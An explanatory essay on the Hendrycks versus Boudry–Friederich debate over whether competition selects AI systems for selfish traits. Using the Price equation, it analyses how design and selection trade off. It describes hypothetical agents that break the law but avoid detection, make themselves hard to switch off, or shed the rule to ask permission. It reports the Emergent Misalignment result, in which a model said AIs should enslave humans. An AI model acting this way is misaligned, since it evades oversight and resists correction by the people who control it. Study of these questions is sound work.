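# Does Deliberate Design Outweigh Natural Selection in AI Development?

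## The argument from selection and the objection from design

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more successors than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it does not depend on genes, and writers soon applied it to machines. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Companies and governments now compete to build AI systems, and they copy and extend the systems that do well. Some researchers make a narrower prediction than Butler's, that this competition will favour traits that no developer set out to build.

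The fullest statement of that worry is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that breeding need not produce anything selfish.

### Hendrycks's argument

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows:

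1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some systems spread more than others because of how they differ.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

The first three steps restate conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory in *The Units of Selection* (1970) to variation, inheritance of that variation, and differences in propagation that depend on it. Together, these conditions are sufficient for selection.

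AI systems vary when two companies start from the same model and give it different instructions. In Hendrycks's example, one company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. Inheritance occurs when a developer adapts last year's model instead of starting afresh. Hendrycks also counts training from scratch as inheritance, since developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Systems propagate at different rates when customers adopt the cheaper or more accurate of two agents and rival firms imitate it. A system's fitness is the rate at which people copy, imitate or build upon it, relative to its rivals.

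Lewontin meant the conditions to be general. He named no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would serve as well as genes, and he did not specify why some variants do better than others. Selection can occur even without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds in a surplus of food. This generality complicates the AI case, because a person who picks the winners is just one more reason why some variants outdo others. Dog breeding therefore satisfies the conditions, as does selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accept this and do not dispute that AI systems can satisfy the conditions too.

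In an appendix Hendrycks gives a stricter version, which follows the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith and his *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). A trait evolves by selection if it varies, if it covaries with how much information individuals leave behind and partly causes that difference, and if successors retain the variation "without developmental bias". The causal clause excludes luck. If a model spreads only because its owner has the largest sales force, selection is not acting on the model's honesty or lack of it. The clause about bias matters more for this dispute, because a developer who alters every new version in the same direction, whatever its parent was like, seems to introduce exactly such a bias. The conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so selection can carry on alongside the redesign, but it no longer settles alone where the trait goes.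 (The Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term and a transmission term, separates the two effects.)

Meeting the conditions shows only that selection occurs. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that selection matter a great deal, which he claims cautiously, writing that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development". He treats the existence of selection as settled and its intensity as the open question. He argues that intensity rises when AIs adapt quickly, when many different AIs exist, and when economic or international competition is fierce.

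Hendrycks first draws on biology to argue that selection favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. Evolution also produces altruism, but he argues that the usual mechanisms behind it will not protect people. Reciprocity lasts while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AIs resemble one another much more than they resemble us. He thinks groups that prosper through internal cooperation would prosper more without human members.

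Hendrycks also makes a commercial argument that does not rely on the example of lions. An agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law has every option that a law-abiding agent has, plus illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it has an advantage when breaking the law is profitable. Similarly, an agent that would be painful to remove from a company's daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. The strength of this argument depends on penalties and buyers. Where regulators catch offenders and customers then leave, the extra options become a disadvantage. Hendrycks presents the scenario as hypothetical, and it is better read as a mechanism to look for than as evidence that the mechanism operates.

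### What "selfish" means here

In this debate, a selfish trait is one that helps a system propagate at the expense of others. The term does not imply intent or malice. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow both the ant and the parasite.

Some of the AI examples of selfishness are surprisingly mild. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word "selfish" to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This includes an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no notion of what a human is, and one that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. In lecture slides with the same title as his paper, Hendrycks (2024) defines "selfish" as egoistic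 plus nepotistic, so the word also covers an AI that sacrifices itself for similar AIs, as a worker bee does for its hive. He adds in his paper's appendix that selfish AIs need not seek power, collude or even preserve themselves, since each of these can sometimes reduce fitness.

Boudry and Friederich think that the word "selfish" has two meanings. One is the metaphor of the selfish gene, in which the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears, a kind of selfishness nobody minds. The other is closer to ordinary usage, in which an AI is selfish if it unconditionally aims to keep existing, whatever its designers want. This distinction is a problem for Hendrycks, because an AI that displaces clerks meets his definition even if an employer bought it for that purpose and it does exactly what its owner asked. Selection could therefore favour traits that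 are selfish in his sense, with serious consequences for the clerks, and still leave open whether any AI resists being switched off.

### The objection and its three claims

Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. A dog that attacks people usually leaves no puppies, because its owners kill it or prevent it from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich place AI systems in the same category. They point out that people decide which systems to develop, approve and put on the market, and that GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by spreading slightly different copies of itself in the wild.

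The objection as critics usually make it contains three separate claims:

- Designers have foresight. They understand AI systems well enough to predict, imperfectly, what a change will do, so new variants do not arise blindly.
- There are few generations. Selection builds a trait up over many rounds of succession, and frontier models have passed through only a small number.
- Developers control copying. They decide which systems have successors and which they will discard.

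Any one of these safeguards can be present without the other two. Farmers before modern genetics controlled which plants and animals reproduced, but they did so over many generations and without knowing how inheritance worked. Their crops sometimes turned poisonous, as potatoes did. Skilled programmers who publish their code may each know exactly what their own changes do, but the software goes through hundreds of versions and nobody controls which of them strangers copy. A model that its makers barely understand, and that thieves copy in its first week, has few generations behind it but lacks the other two safeguards.

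The claims also concern different parts of the evolutionary process. Foresight affects where variants come from, the number of generations limits how far selection can carry a trait, and control over copying determines which traits selection favours. Boudry and Friederich rely mostly on the choice among variants, since a breeder who picks well can get tame dogs out of random mutation. Their argument could therefore hold even if engineers have little idea what a training run will produce. But they acknowledge that it would fail if humans lost control over copying. If AIs "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing over many generations, they agree with Hendrycks about the danger.

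Defenders of the evolutionary argument reply that selection acts on the designers' own choices, because developers who decline to build what competition rewards lose ground to those who build it. They also argue that selection speeds up once agents exist in many variants, which are easy to produce because altering a prompt or a tool takes minutes and requires no new model.

By 2026 the published argument had moved to how near the feral case is. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction,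 and that the ecosystem scenario is further off than *Evolvable AI* suggests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that where harm could be irreversible, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because this argument is about what to do under uncertainty, it can be sound even if Boudry is right that the ecosystem scenario is further off.

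### What might be under selection

Lewontin's conditions apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, and he discussed cases from molecules to communities of species. AI development has at least five candidates, including base models and agent variants. A base model is a large trained model from which developers make fine-tuned versions and agents. An agent variant is a working agent that differs from others in its prompt, tools, memory, surrounding code or fine-tuning.

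| Candidate | How variants differ | What counts as a successor | Who mostly chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Architecture, data, scale | A new large model that reuses earlier data, code or outputs | A few developers |
| Releases | Behaviour, price, features | The next public version | Developers, then customers |
| Agent variants | Prompt, tools, memory, code, fine-tuning | An altered copy | Users and the companies that deploy agents |
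| Research methods | Ways of designing, training and testing | Adoption by another team | Researchers and their managers |
| Firms | Strategy, safety policy | Growth, or imitation by rivals | Customers, investors, governments |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. When Boudry and Friederich cite GPT-4 and GPT-5, they are counting base models or releases, which have few successors, each resulting from someone's decision. Hendrycks mostly has in mind agents that users adapt to their own tasks, and he expects many generations of them to pass within minutes.

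His historical evidence, however, concerns research methods. He begins with Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose rules people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models then showed abilities their makers had not anticipated. Researchers moved to methods that performed better but they understood less. This is the closest the paper comes to an observed case of competition spreading a trait that few people wanted. But it is only one sequence of events, and the researchers knew what they were giving up.

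More recent writers look beyond the model itself. Müller and colleagues include an AI system's components, learning rules and deployment conditions among the things that can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessors to examine both the model and the agentic system around it. This advice fits a distinction in the philosophy of biology, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, between replicators, which make copies of themselves, and interactors, on which selection acts directly. A customer who keeps one agent and drops another is judging a model, a prompt and tools working together, but the prompt may be the only part that then spreads. A developer can therefore control every base model it trains but have much less control over the agents that others build on them.

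Selection on one candidate can also oppose selection on another. Lewontin describes a mutant in the fungus *Aspergillus* whose abnormal particles outcompete the normal ones inside the cell, but an organism with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, an agent variant that flatters its users might spread through a firm's products while ruining the firm's reputation.

### What it would mean for design to "overwhelm" selection

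Someone who says that deliberate design overwhelms natural selection may mean that selection is absent. Boudry and Friederich attribute such a view to Zador and LeCun, who argued in 2019 that AIs would not develop a drive for dominance because natural selection would not have produced them. The claim is hard to defend for any row of the table if selection requires only Lewontin's minimal conditions of variation, resemblance and unequal success. It could be defended under a stricter definition. Müller and colleagues seem to use one, since they write that evolvable AI "may soon emerge".

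A weaker reading is that selection is present but has little effect. Hendrycks says that to establish this, a critic would have to show that AIs adapt slowly, that there are few different agents, and that there is little competition. These are matters of degree, and the answer may differ between base models and agent variants.

Boudry and Friederich hold that selection is strong but people direct it, a possibility that Hendrycks's list leaves out. Dog breeding works because breeders select intensely. They don't claim that human direction guarantees safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

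Hendrycks does not separate artificial from natural selection. He argues that companies choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich object that this shifts the definition, because his evidence that selection breeds selfishness comes from unguided cases, while his conclusion covers guided ones. Their objection applies to his examples of lions and flukes, but it does not refute his commercial argument about agents with weaker constraints, which already concerned human buyers and employers. On that argument, the two sides disagree about the factual question of whether developers can keep their own criteria when choosing which systems to build on, or must adopt those set by competition.

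## How to measure design against selection

Comparing design with selection requires a common scale. Biologists have one in the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. Its selection term measures change that occurs because some parents leave more successors than others, and its transmission term measures change that occurs because successors differ from their parents. Both terms are in the units of the trait. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that nothing in the equation is specific to living things. The parents can be this year's AI agents, and the successors can be the agents that people make from them.

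### The Price equation

Take a population of agents and sort it into lineages, numbered by *i*. Each lineage has five quantities:

- qᵢ is its share of the current population.
- zᵢ is its score on the trait of interest, such as deference to users.
- wᵢ is its fitness, here the number of successors per agent.
- qᵢ′ is the share of the next population that descends from it.
- zᵢ′ is the average score of those descendants.

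A bar over a letter means the average across the whole population, so z̄ is the current average score and w̄ is the average fitness. The symbol Δ means a change, so Δzᵢ is zᵢ′ − zᵢ, and Δz̄ is the change in the average score. The share qᵢ′ depends on ancestry, not resemblance. If a developer builds an agent from a deferential parent and removes all the deference, the agent still counts towards its parent's lineage.

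The new average is Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ and the old one is Σ qᵢzᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all lineages. Take the old from the new, then add and subtract Σ qᵢ′zᵢ, and the result is the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives before any other:

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The sum on the left is the selection term. It keeps every lineage at its old score and changes only the shares. The sum on the right is the transmission term, which takes the new shares as given and adds up how far descendants have moved from their parents. Because qᵢ′ equals qᵢwᵢ/w̄, the same equation has a more familiar statistical form:

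w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if lineages that score higher on the trait tend to have more successors and negative if they tend to have fewer. E(w Δz) is the average change in the trait from parent to successor, with each lineage weighted by its fitness.

If customers adopt one agent three times as often as another, the agents' shares change but their scores do not, so the effect belongs to the selection term. If a developer retrains a successor to be more deferential than its parent, the score changes between parent and successor, so the effect belongs to the transmission term. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, sorts cultural change in the same way. He lists deliberate strategies, memory lapses and learning biases among the reasons what people produce differs in consistent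 directions from what they learned. He also notes that Lamarck, who thought organisms change to meet felt needs, in effect attributed good design to the transmission term. Darwin's insight was that good design could arise even if that term were zero. Claiming that developers have foresight amounts to saying that AI development is closer to Lamarck's picture than to Darwin's.

The transmission term, however, covers every change other than selection, including changes nobody designed. Frank gives lightning strikes as an example, and a training run that accidentally makes a model less deferential also counts. A large transmission term is therefore necessary for design to have prevailed, but someone must still check that the designers wanted the change.

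### A worked example

Suppose that two lineages of agents are equally common. The deferential lineage scores 0.8 on deference to users and the independent lineage scores 0.4, so the average is 0.6. Each deferential agent has one successor and each independent agent has three, perhaps because agents that seldom stop to ask permission finish more work. Average fitness is 2. (All the numbers are invented.)

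One of every four successors descends from the deferential lineage and the other three from the independent lineage. If successors are exact copies of their parents, the new average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so selection alone has lowered deference by 0.1. Calculating the change from the covariance gives the same result. The average of fitness times score is 1.0 and the product of the two averages is 1.2, so the covariance is −0.2. Dividing this by the average fitness of 2 gives −0.1.

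Now suppose that designers adjust every successor by the same amount.

| What designers do | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise deference by 0.15 | −0.10 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| Raise deference by 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Raise deference by 0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Make no correction, because they cannot measure the trait | −0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

We can now test whether design overwhelms selection by checking whether the transmission term opposes the selection term and is larger. Only the designers who add 0.15 meet this standard. Those who add 0.05 slow the fall in deference but do not stop it. The designers in the bottom row may be very skilled and may have improved the agents' speed, price and accuracy, but this does not help preserve deference, because they cannot see it.

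In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) compares the selection and transmission terms, when they oppose each other, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes, selection over transmission. The result is zero when they balance, positive when selection is stronger and negative when transmission is stronger. In base 10, the result is about −0.18 for the designers who add 0.15 and 0.30 for those who add 0.05.

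The effect of design also depends on which agents the designers correct, because the transmission term gives more weight to lineages with more successors. If designers raise the trait value by 0.2 only in successors of the independent lineage, the term is 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15. If they make the same correction only in the deferential lineage, it is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. Even a developer that perfects an agent therefore does little for the average if few people build on that agent.

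Frank shows that the relative strength of design and selection shifts as a population evolves, because selection uses up the differences it acts on. The stronger force in one round may therefore be the weaker in the next. Suppose that the two lineages keep their fitnesses of 1 and 3 and no new variants appear. The selection term is then −0.10 in the first round, −0.06 in the second and about −0.03 in the third, as the deferential lineage dwindles. If designers add only 0.05 each round, selection outweighs their effect in the first two rounds but not in the third. A steady supply of new variants would restore the selection pressure against them. The Price equation cannot forecast which will happen, since it describes a single round that has already taken place. Forecasts need further assumptions, such as those of the breeder's equation, which predicts the response to selection from its strength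 and the trait's heritability.

### Telling the two terms apart

The direction in which a trait changes does not show whether selection or transmission changed it. Nettle demonstrates this by simulating populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five members of the previous generation. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. In one simulation, learners prefer teachers with simple songs, so selection simplifies the music. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget awkward details, so transmission simplifies it. In a third, learners prefer virtuosos with complicated songs but forget more of the complexity than their preference adds, so songs still become simpler. The graphs of the three populations look almost identical.

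In the population that admires virtuosos, transmission clearly overwhelms selection, though because of forgetting, not design. The example also shows why a run of increasingly deferential AI models would be weak evidence that developers had made them that way, because customers might have abandoned the less deferential ones. Separating the two explanations requires a record of which systems came from which, how many successors each had, and how parents and successors scored on the same test.

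Researchers have measured selection and transmission separately in people. Nettle describes work by Eriksson and Coultas on disgusting content in stories, which measured separately which stories participants chose to read and how they changed a story when retelling it. Both processes favoured more disgusting content, so selection and transmission can act in the same direction. In other experiments, each participant reproduces a story or other material and passes it to exactly one more person. Everyone has the same fitness, so there can be no selection, yet the material changes quickly and in systematic directions. These results suggest that the transmission term can be large when people do the copying, but they do not show that it will be large in the direction someone intends, because the participants were trying to reproduce the material, not improve it.

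### Fisher's theorem and its missing term

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. Replace z with w, set the transmission term to zero, and the equation reduces to

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

where Var(w) is the variance of fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness can never fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. In the worked example the variance is 1 and the average fitness is 2, so average fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5.

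If the theorem applied to AI development, it would support a strong prediction that AI systems will become ever better at spreading. But it requires successors to have the same fitness as their parents. Suppose developers rebuild the successors of the independent lineage so thoroughly that their fitness averages 2 instead of 3. Selection still adds 0.5, but transmission subtracts 0.75, so average fitness falls from 2 to 1.75. A better redesign could raise average fitness by far more than the variance would suggest. Once successors differ greatly from their parents, the parents' success is a poor guide to how the successors will do. Harris (2026) makes this point about systems that design their own successors in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He writes that an increase in average fitness is guaranteed only when mutation rates are very low, and that such systems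 would be very far from that condition.

The simple reading of the theorem can fail even when every copy is perfect. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* notes that this reading holds only under very restrictive conditions, and sets out the general case, in which the fitness of each type may depend on how common the others are. For example, an agent that undercuts its rivals on price loses its advantage once they all charge low prices. Fisher did not intend the simple reading. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) reports that he insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. His theorem concerned only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from shifts in gene frequencies, with each gene's average effect on fitness held constant.

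### What the equation leaves open

Some biologists think the Price equation is true but empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's advice that to win, you must score more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but replies that this advice is exactly what a child learning the game needs to hear. In the dispute about AI, too, the equation defines what it means for design to outweigh selection, but showing whether it does requires separate evidence.

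The equation also does not identify causes. Frank describes the split as pure algebra, which has a causal meaning only when someone specifies what would have happened otherwise. In the worked example, the selection term would still be −0.1 if the independent agents succeeded only because of a larger sales force. Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement therefore needs a separate test, such as offering customers agents that differ only in deference. The equation does not explain why designers added 0.05 rather than 0.15, either. They may have lacked the skill, or they may have feared losing customers to a less scrupulous rival, in which case competition has limited the transmission term as well.

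The size of each term depends on what one counts. Suppose a single company makes both lineages, and an analyst counts companies instead of agents. The analyst now has one parent, with a score of 0.6, and one successor, with a score of 0.5. With only one company, the covariance is zero, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. The analyst might conclude that the company had designed its agents to be less deferential, when its customers had chosen among them. Frank states the general rule that selection inside a group appears as a transmission effect when one counts groups. A claim that design outweighs selection is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the units are agents, releases or firms.

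Fixing the unit still leaves more than one way to divide the total. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version that takes the covariance of fitness with the successors' scores and leaves the change from parent to successor unweighted. If designers raise only the independent lineage, by 0.2, the usual version gives −0.10 for selection and +0.15 for design, while this one gives −0.05 and +0.10. The average rises by 0.05 either way. When the two terms have opposite signs in both versions, the same term is larger in size in each, but the ratio between them differs.

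The equation also requires every successor to have a parent. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes it as exact for any closed population, meaning one that nothing enters from outside. AI models often draw on the data, code and outputs of several predecessors. As Frank explains, the equation can handle this by assigning each parent a fraction of the successor, but those fractions may be guesswork. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. The results are likely to be more reliable for agents that someone has copied and edited than for a new base model.

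### When designers choose among candidates

Besides changing successors, designers make several versions and keep the best. In a posthumously published manuscript, Price (1995) argued that selection extends well beyond genetics and described trial-and-error learning as learning by selection. By that standard, a developer's choice among finished models is selection too. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, start from Price's definition and distinguish subset selection from generative selection. Picking one model from a finished batch is subset selection.

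Suppose that a developer starts from a release that scores 0.6 on deference and trains four candidates, which score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Their average is still 0.6, so training has not changed deference on average. The developer releases the candidate that scores 0.8 and deletes the rest. The whole gain of 0.2 falls in the selection term if the units are candidates, because one candidate was copied and three were not. It falls in the transmission term if the units are public releases, because a parent at 0.6 then has a successor at 0.8. The developer's choice was deliberate however the units are defined, so design and selection can overlap, and the transmission term can understate how much designers have done.

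Boudry and Friederich's argument from dog breeding therefore requires that the systems people want be the ones that leave successors, which would give the covariance the right sign. It does not require a large transmission term. If companies copy the most capable designs, as Hendrycks expects, and those designs happen to be less deferential, the covariance between deference and number of successors will be negative even though a person made every choice.

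## How far designers' foresight reaches

Designers who can predict what a change will do don't have to build every variant to see which ones fail. Boudry and Friederich give the example of modern aircraft, which engineers developed partly by trial and error, but also by learning enough physics to reject many bad designs before building them. AI developers' partial understanding likewise lets them replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly has to make small modifications.

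Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith to argue that designers' foresight makes evolution faster and also less like natural selection in the wild.

### Darwinian spaces

A population either meets Lewontin's conditions or does not. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith asked instead how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. He treated each kind of resemblance as a dimension, so a population becomes a point in a space and the clearest cases sit together in one corner. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews named after the book, discuss five main dimensions:

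- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely successors resemble their parents. If it is very low, copying mistakes destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate.
- Abundance of variation (V) is how much individuals differ, and so how much selection has to work on.
- Competitive interaction (α) is how far one individual's reproductive success affects another's.
- Continuity of the fitness landscape (C) is how far similar variants have similar fitness. If it is very low, no path of small improvements leads to the best designs and the population gets stuck.
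- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is how far success results from what an individual is like. If it is very low, success is a matter of luck and the population merely drifts.

Three more dimensions describe reproduction. The bottleneck (B) is narrow when a new individual starts from something as small as a single cell. G is the division between parts that reproduce and parts that do not, and I is the overall integration of the individual. People and oak trees score high on all three, unlike buffalo herds.

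Populations can move through the space. The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled ancestors that competed with one another, but they have largely stopped competing, except when they become cancerous, so α has fallen. S has fallen too, because only the germ line produces eggs and sperm, and whether a cell leaves descendants in the next generation now depends on its location. Godfrey-Smith calls this movement away from the clearest cases "de-Darwinizing".

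AI systems differ in where they fall in this space. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so H, the fidelity of inheritance, is almost perfect for agents that people duplicate. It is lower for a new base model that inherits only data and methods. C, the degree to which small changes have small effects on fitness, is hard to judge because a small edit to a prompt sometimes changes an agent's behaviour a great deal. S, the degree to which success depends on an agent's own features, is lower when an agent wins because of a large sales force.

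Boudry and Friederich add that AI companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes their lineages, and they think this makes selection less effective. This seems the weaker part of their case. As they acknowledge, bacteria routinely exchange genes across lineages, and bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. This is an addition to the eight above, but the list is open, and Dennett himself proposes two further dimensions. In later work on culture, which Boudry and Friederich follow, Dennett compared traditions by whether their design comes from the top down, whether the search for new variants is directed, and how much anyone understands. Together, these measures range from undirected evolution that nobody understands to deliberate planning.

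Human involvement alone does not make a population's evolution more planned. Dennett imagines a computer that reads a couple's genomes, mixes them and turns the result into real DNA for an egg. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the child would be the couple's offspring. Copying an agent through a company's servers is likewise inheritance. The engineers make the process less Darwinian only if they steer it.

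Nettle observes that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include human culture, so the question is how useful the label is. For AI, that depends on the trait. A dog breeder may closely direct coat colour while paying no attention to the shape of the hip joint. Darwin recognised this limit. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A single score for how directed AI development is would therefore hide the most important difference, between traits developers can foresee and those they cannot.

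### Where foresight comes from

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all genuine gains in knowledge depend on blind variation and selective retention. This process needs a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones that succeed. Blind variation, in his sense, can be systematic. A radar that sweeps the whole sky in a fixed order is searching blindly, because where it points does not depend on where the aircraft are. A trial is also blind if it does not use the direction of the previous trial's error.

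Campbell knew that people seldom rely on blind trial alone. An animal can see obstacles instead of walking into them, and an engineer can calculate that a wing would snap before building it. But he held that such shortcuts are themselves products of earlier blind variation and selection, and that each still involves some blind search, as when a person imagines several solutions and discards most of them. On this account, foresight is a store of past results, so it works well when a new case resembles old ones, and the search becomes blind again when it doesn't.

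Campbell's account does not refute Boudry and Friederich, since stored knowledge does direct what people try next, but it implies that how far designers can foresee results depends on the state of the relevant science. Engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate the lift of a wing that nobody has built, but AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating which dispositions a set of training data will produce.

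Boudry and Friederich largely accept this. They write that if AI systems become more opaque, engineering will in a sense return to a more primitive stage of trial and error. They compare this to mutagenesis, in which plant breeders bombard genes with radiation and look for useful mutants. They reply that breeders still choose which mutants to keep, but this holds only for traits the breeders can observe.

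Their paper opens with Orgel's second rule, named after the chemist Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." In other words, evolution may be able to do something even if nobody can think how. Likewise in AI, if a developer can't imagine how an unwanted trait might spread, that is only weak evidence that it won't. But evolution seems clever because it involves an immense number of trials, so the rule doesn't apply with the same force to a process with few trials.

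### Competition without cumulative selection

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) developed this last point into an argument against careless talk of evolution. He responded to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics by asking how much pressure there would be.

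Corporations compete, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes die. But a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because a company's character comes largely from its senior officers, who cannot be copied. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate over no more than four generations. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and still be intact when another gene arises that depends on it.

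Yudkowsky then compares how much information each process contributes. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a market in which one company in eight survives contributes three bits. A complex feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify. He concludes that human intelligence produces nearly all of that complexity and that bankruptcy adds only a few bits.

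Nanodevices, or self-replicating molecular machines, could copy their instructions perfectly for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky argues that they would hardly evolve if designers encrypted the instructions so that changing one bit scrambled the whole. Even if a heritable assembly fault slipped through and cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the advantage would be only one part in a hundred million. The fault might correlate perfectly with faster reproduction, but the Price equation uses covariance, which, unlike correlation, shrinks as the differences get smaller, so the population average would barely change.

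His conditions for building complex adaptations are therefore much stricter than Lewontin's for selection. The population needs substantial variation in both characteristics and reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, faithful inheritance over long periods and frequent replacement of a large share of its members. These conditions must hold over many iterations. Agents that people copy exactly can meet the inheritance condition more easily than companies can, but exact copying alone produces no new variation.

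A commenter on the post pointed out that selection can have serious results without building anything complex. Suppose self-copying machines contain a circuit that switches off replication, and one mutation disables it. The mutant's descendants will multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Removing a safeguard takes much less selection than creating an organ. An AI agent whose prompt has lost the line telling it to ask permission could spread in the same way if customers prefer it. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong one against AI gradually evolving an elaborate survival instinct, but it gives little reason to rule out the loss of simple restraints.

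His comparison also includes only two sources of complexity, human intelligence and selection among competitors. Neural networks have a third, which is training.

### What developers specify and what training produces

The developers of a large language model specify its architecture, choose its data and define an objective, the score that training is meant to improve. They do not write the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Training starts from weights set largely at random. The computer measures the model's error on a batch of examples, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this many times on new examples. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent.

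Gradient descent is not blind by Campbell's test, because each step uses the direction of the last error, but it uses only the error that the objective measures. Two sets of weights can score equally well on the training examples and behave differently on other inputs. Training is therefore directed with respect to the objective, while other traits depend on the data, the starting weights and the details of the procedure in ways that developers mostly cannot calculate.

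Developers can forecast a trait well when it is the training objective itself. OpenAI reported in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. But a forecast of average error is little help in predicting what the model will do when a user makes an unusual request.

A 2025 experiment shows how far a model's behavior can depart from what its trainers specified. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI's place in the world. Yet on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time.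 The original model almost never did.

The researchers also trained a model on similar code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered, and someone assembling a dataset might overlook that kind of detail.

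Breeders call a similar effect a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait also changes a linked trait that nobody selected for. The resemblance is only partial, because Betley and colleagues trained one model and did not select among many. They also chose unusual data, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has such side effects.

Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when testers let two copies of the model talk freely, the conversations drifted towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended in emojis or silence. The company found this pattern only by running long conversations between finished models. Anthropic called the pattern strong and unexpected, and said it had emerged without intentional training.

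Neither trait is selfish in the sense used in this debate. A taste for spiritual conversation has no obvious effect on how many successors a model has, and a company that noticed its assistant praising the enslavement of humanity would withdraw it. The two cases show that training produces variation its designers did not foresee, but they don't show which way selection acts on that variation.

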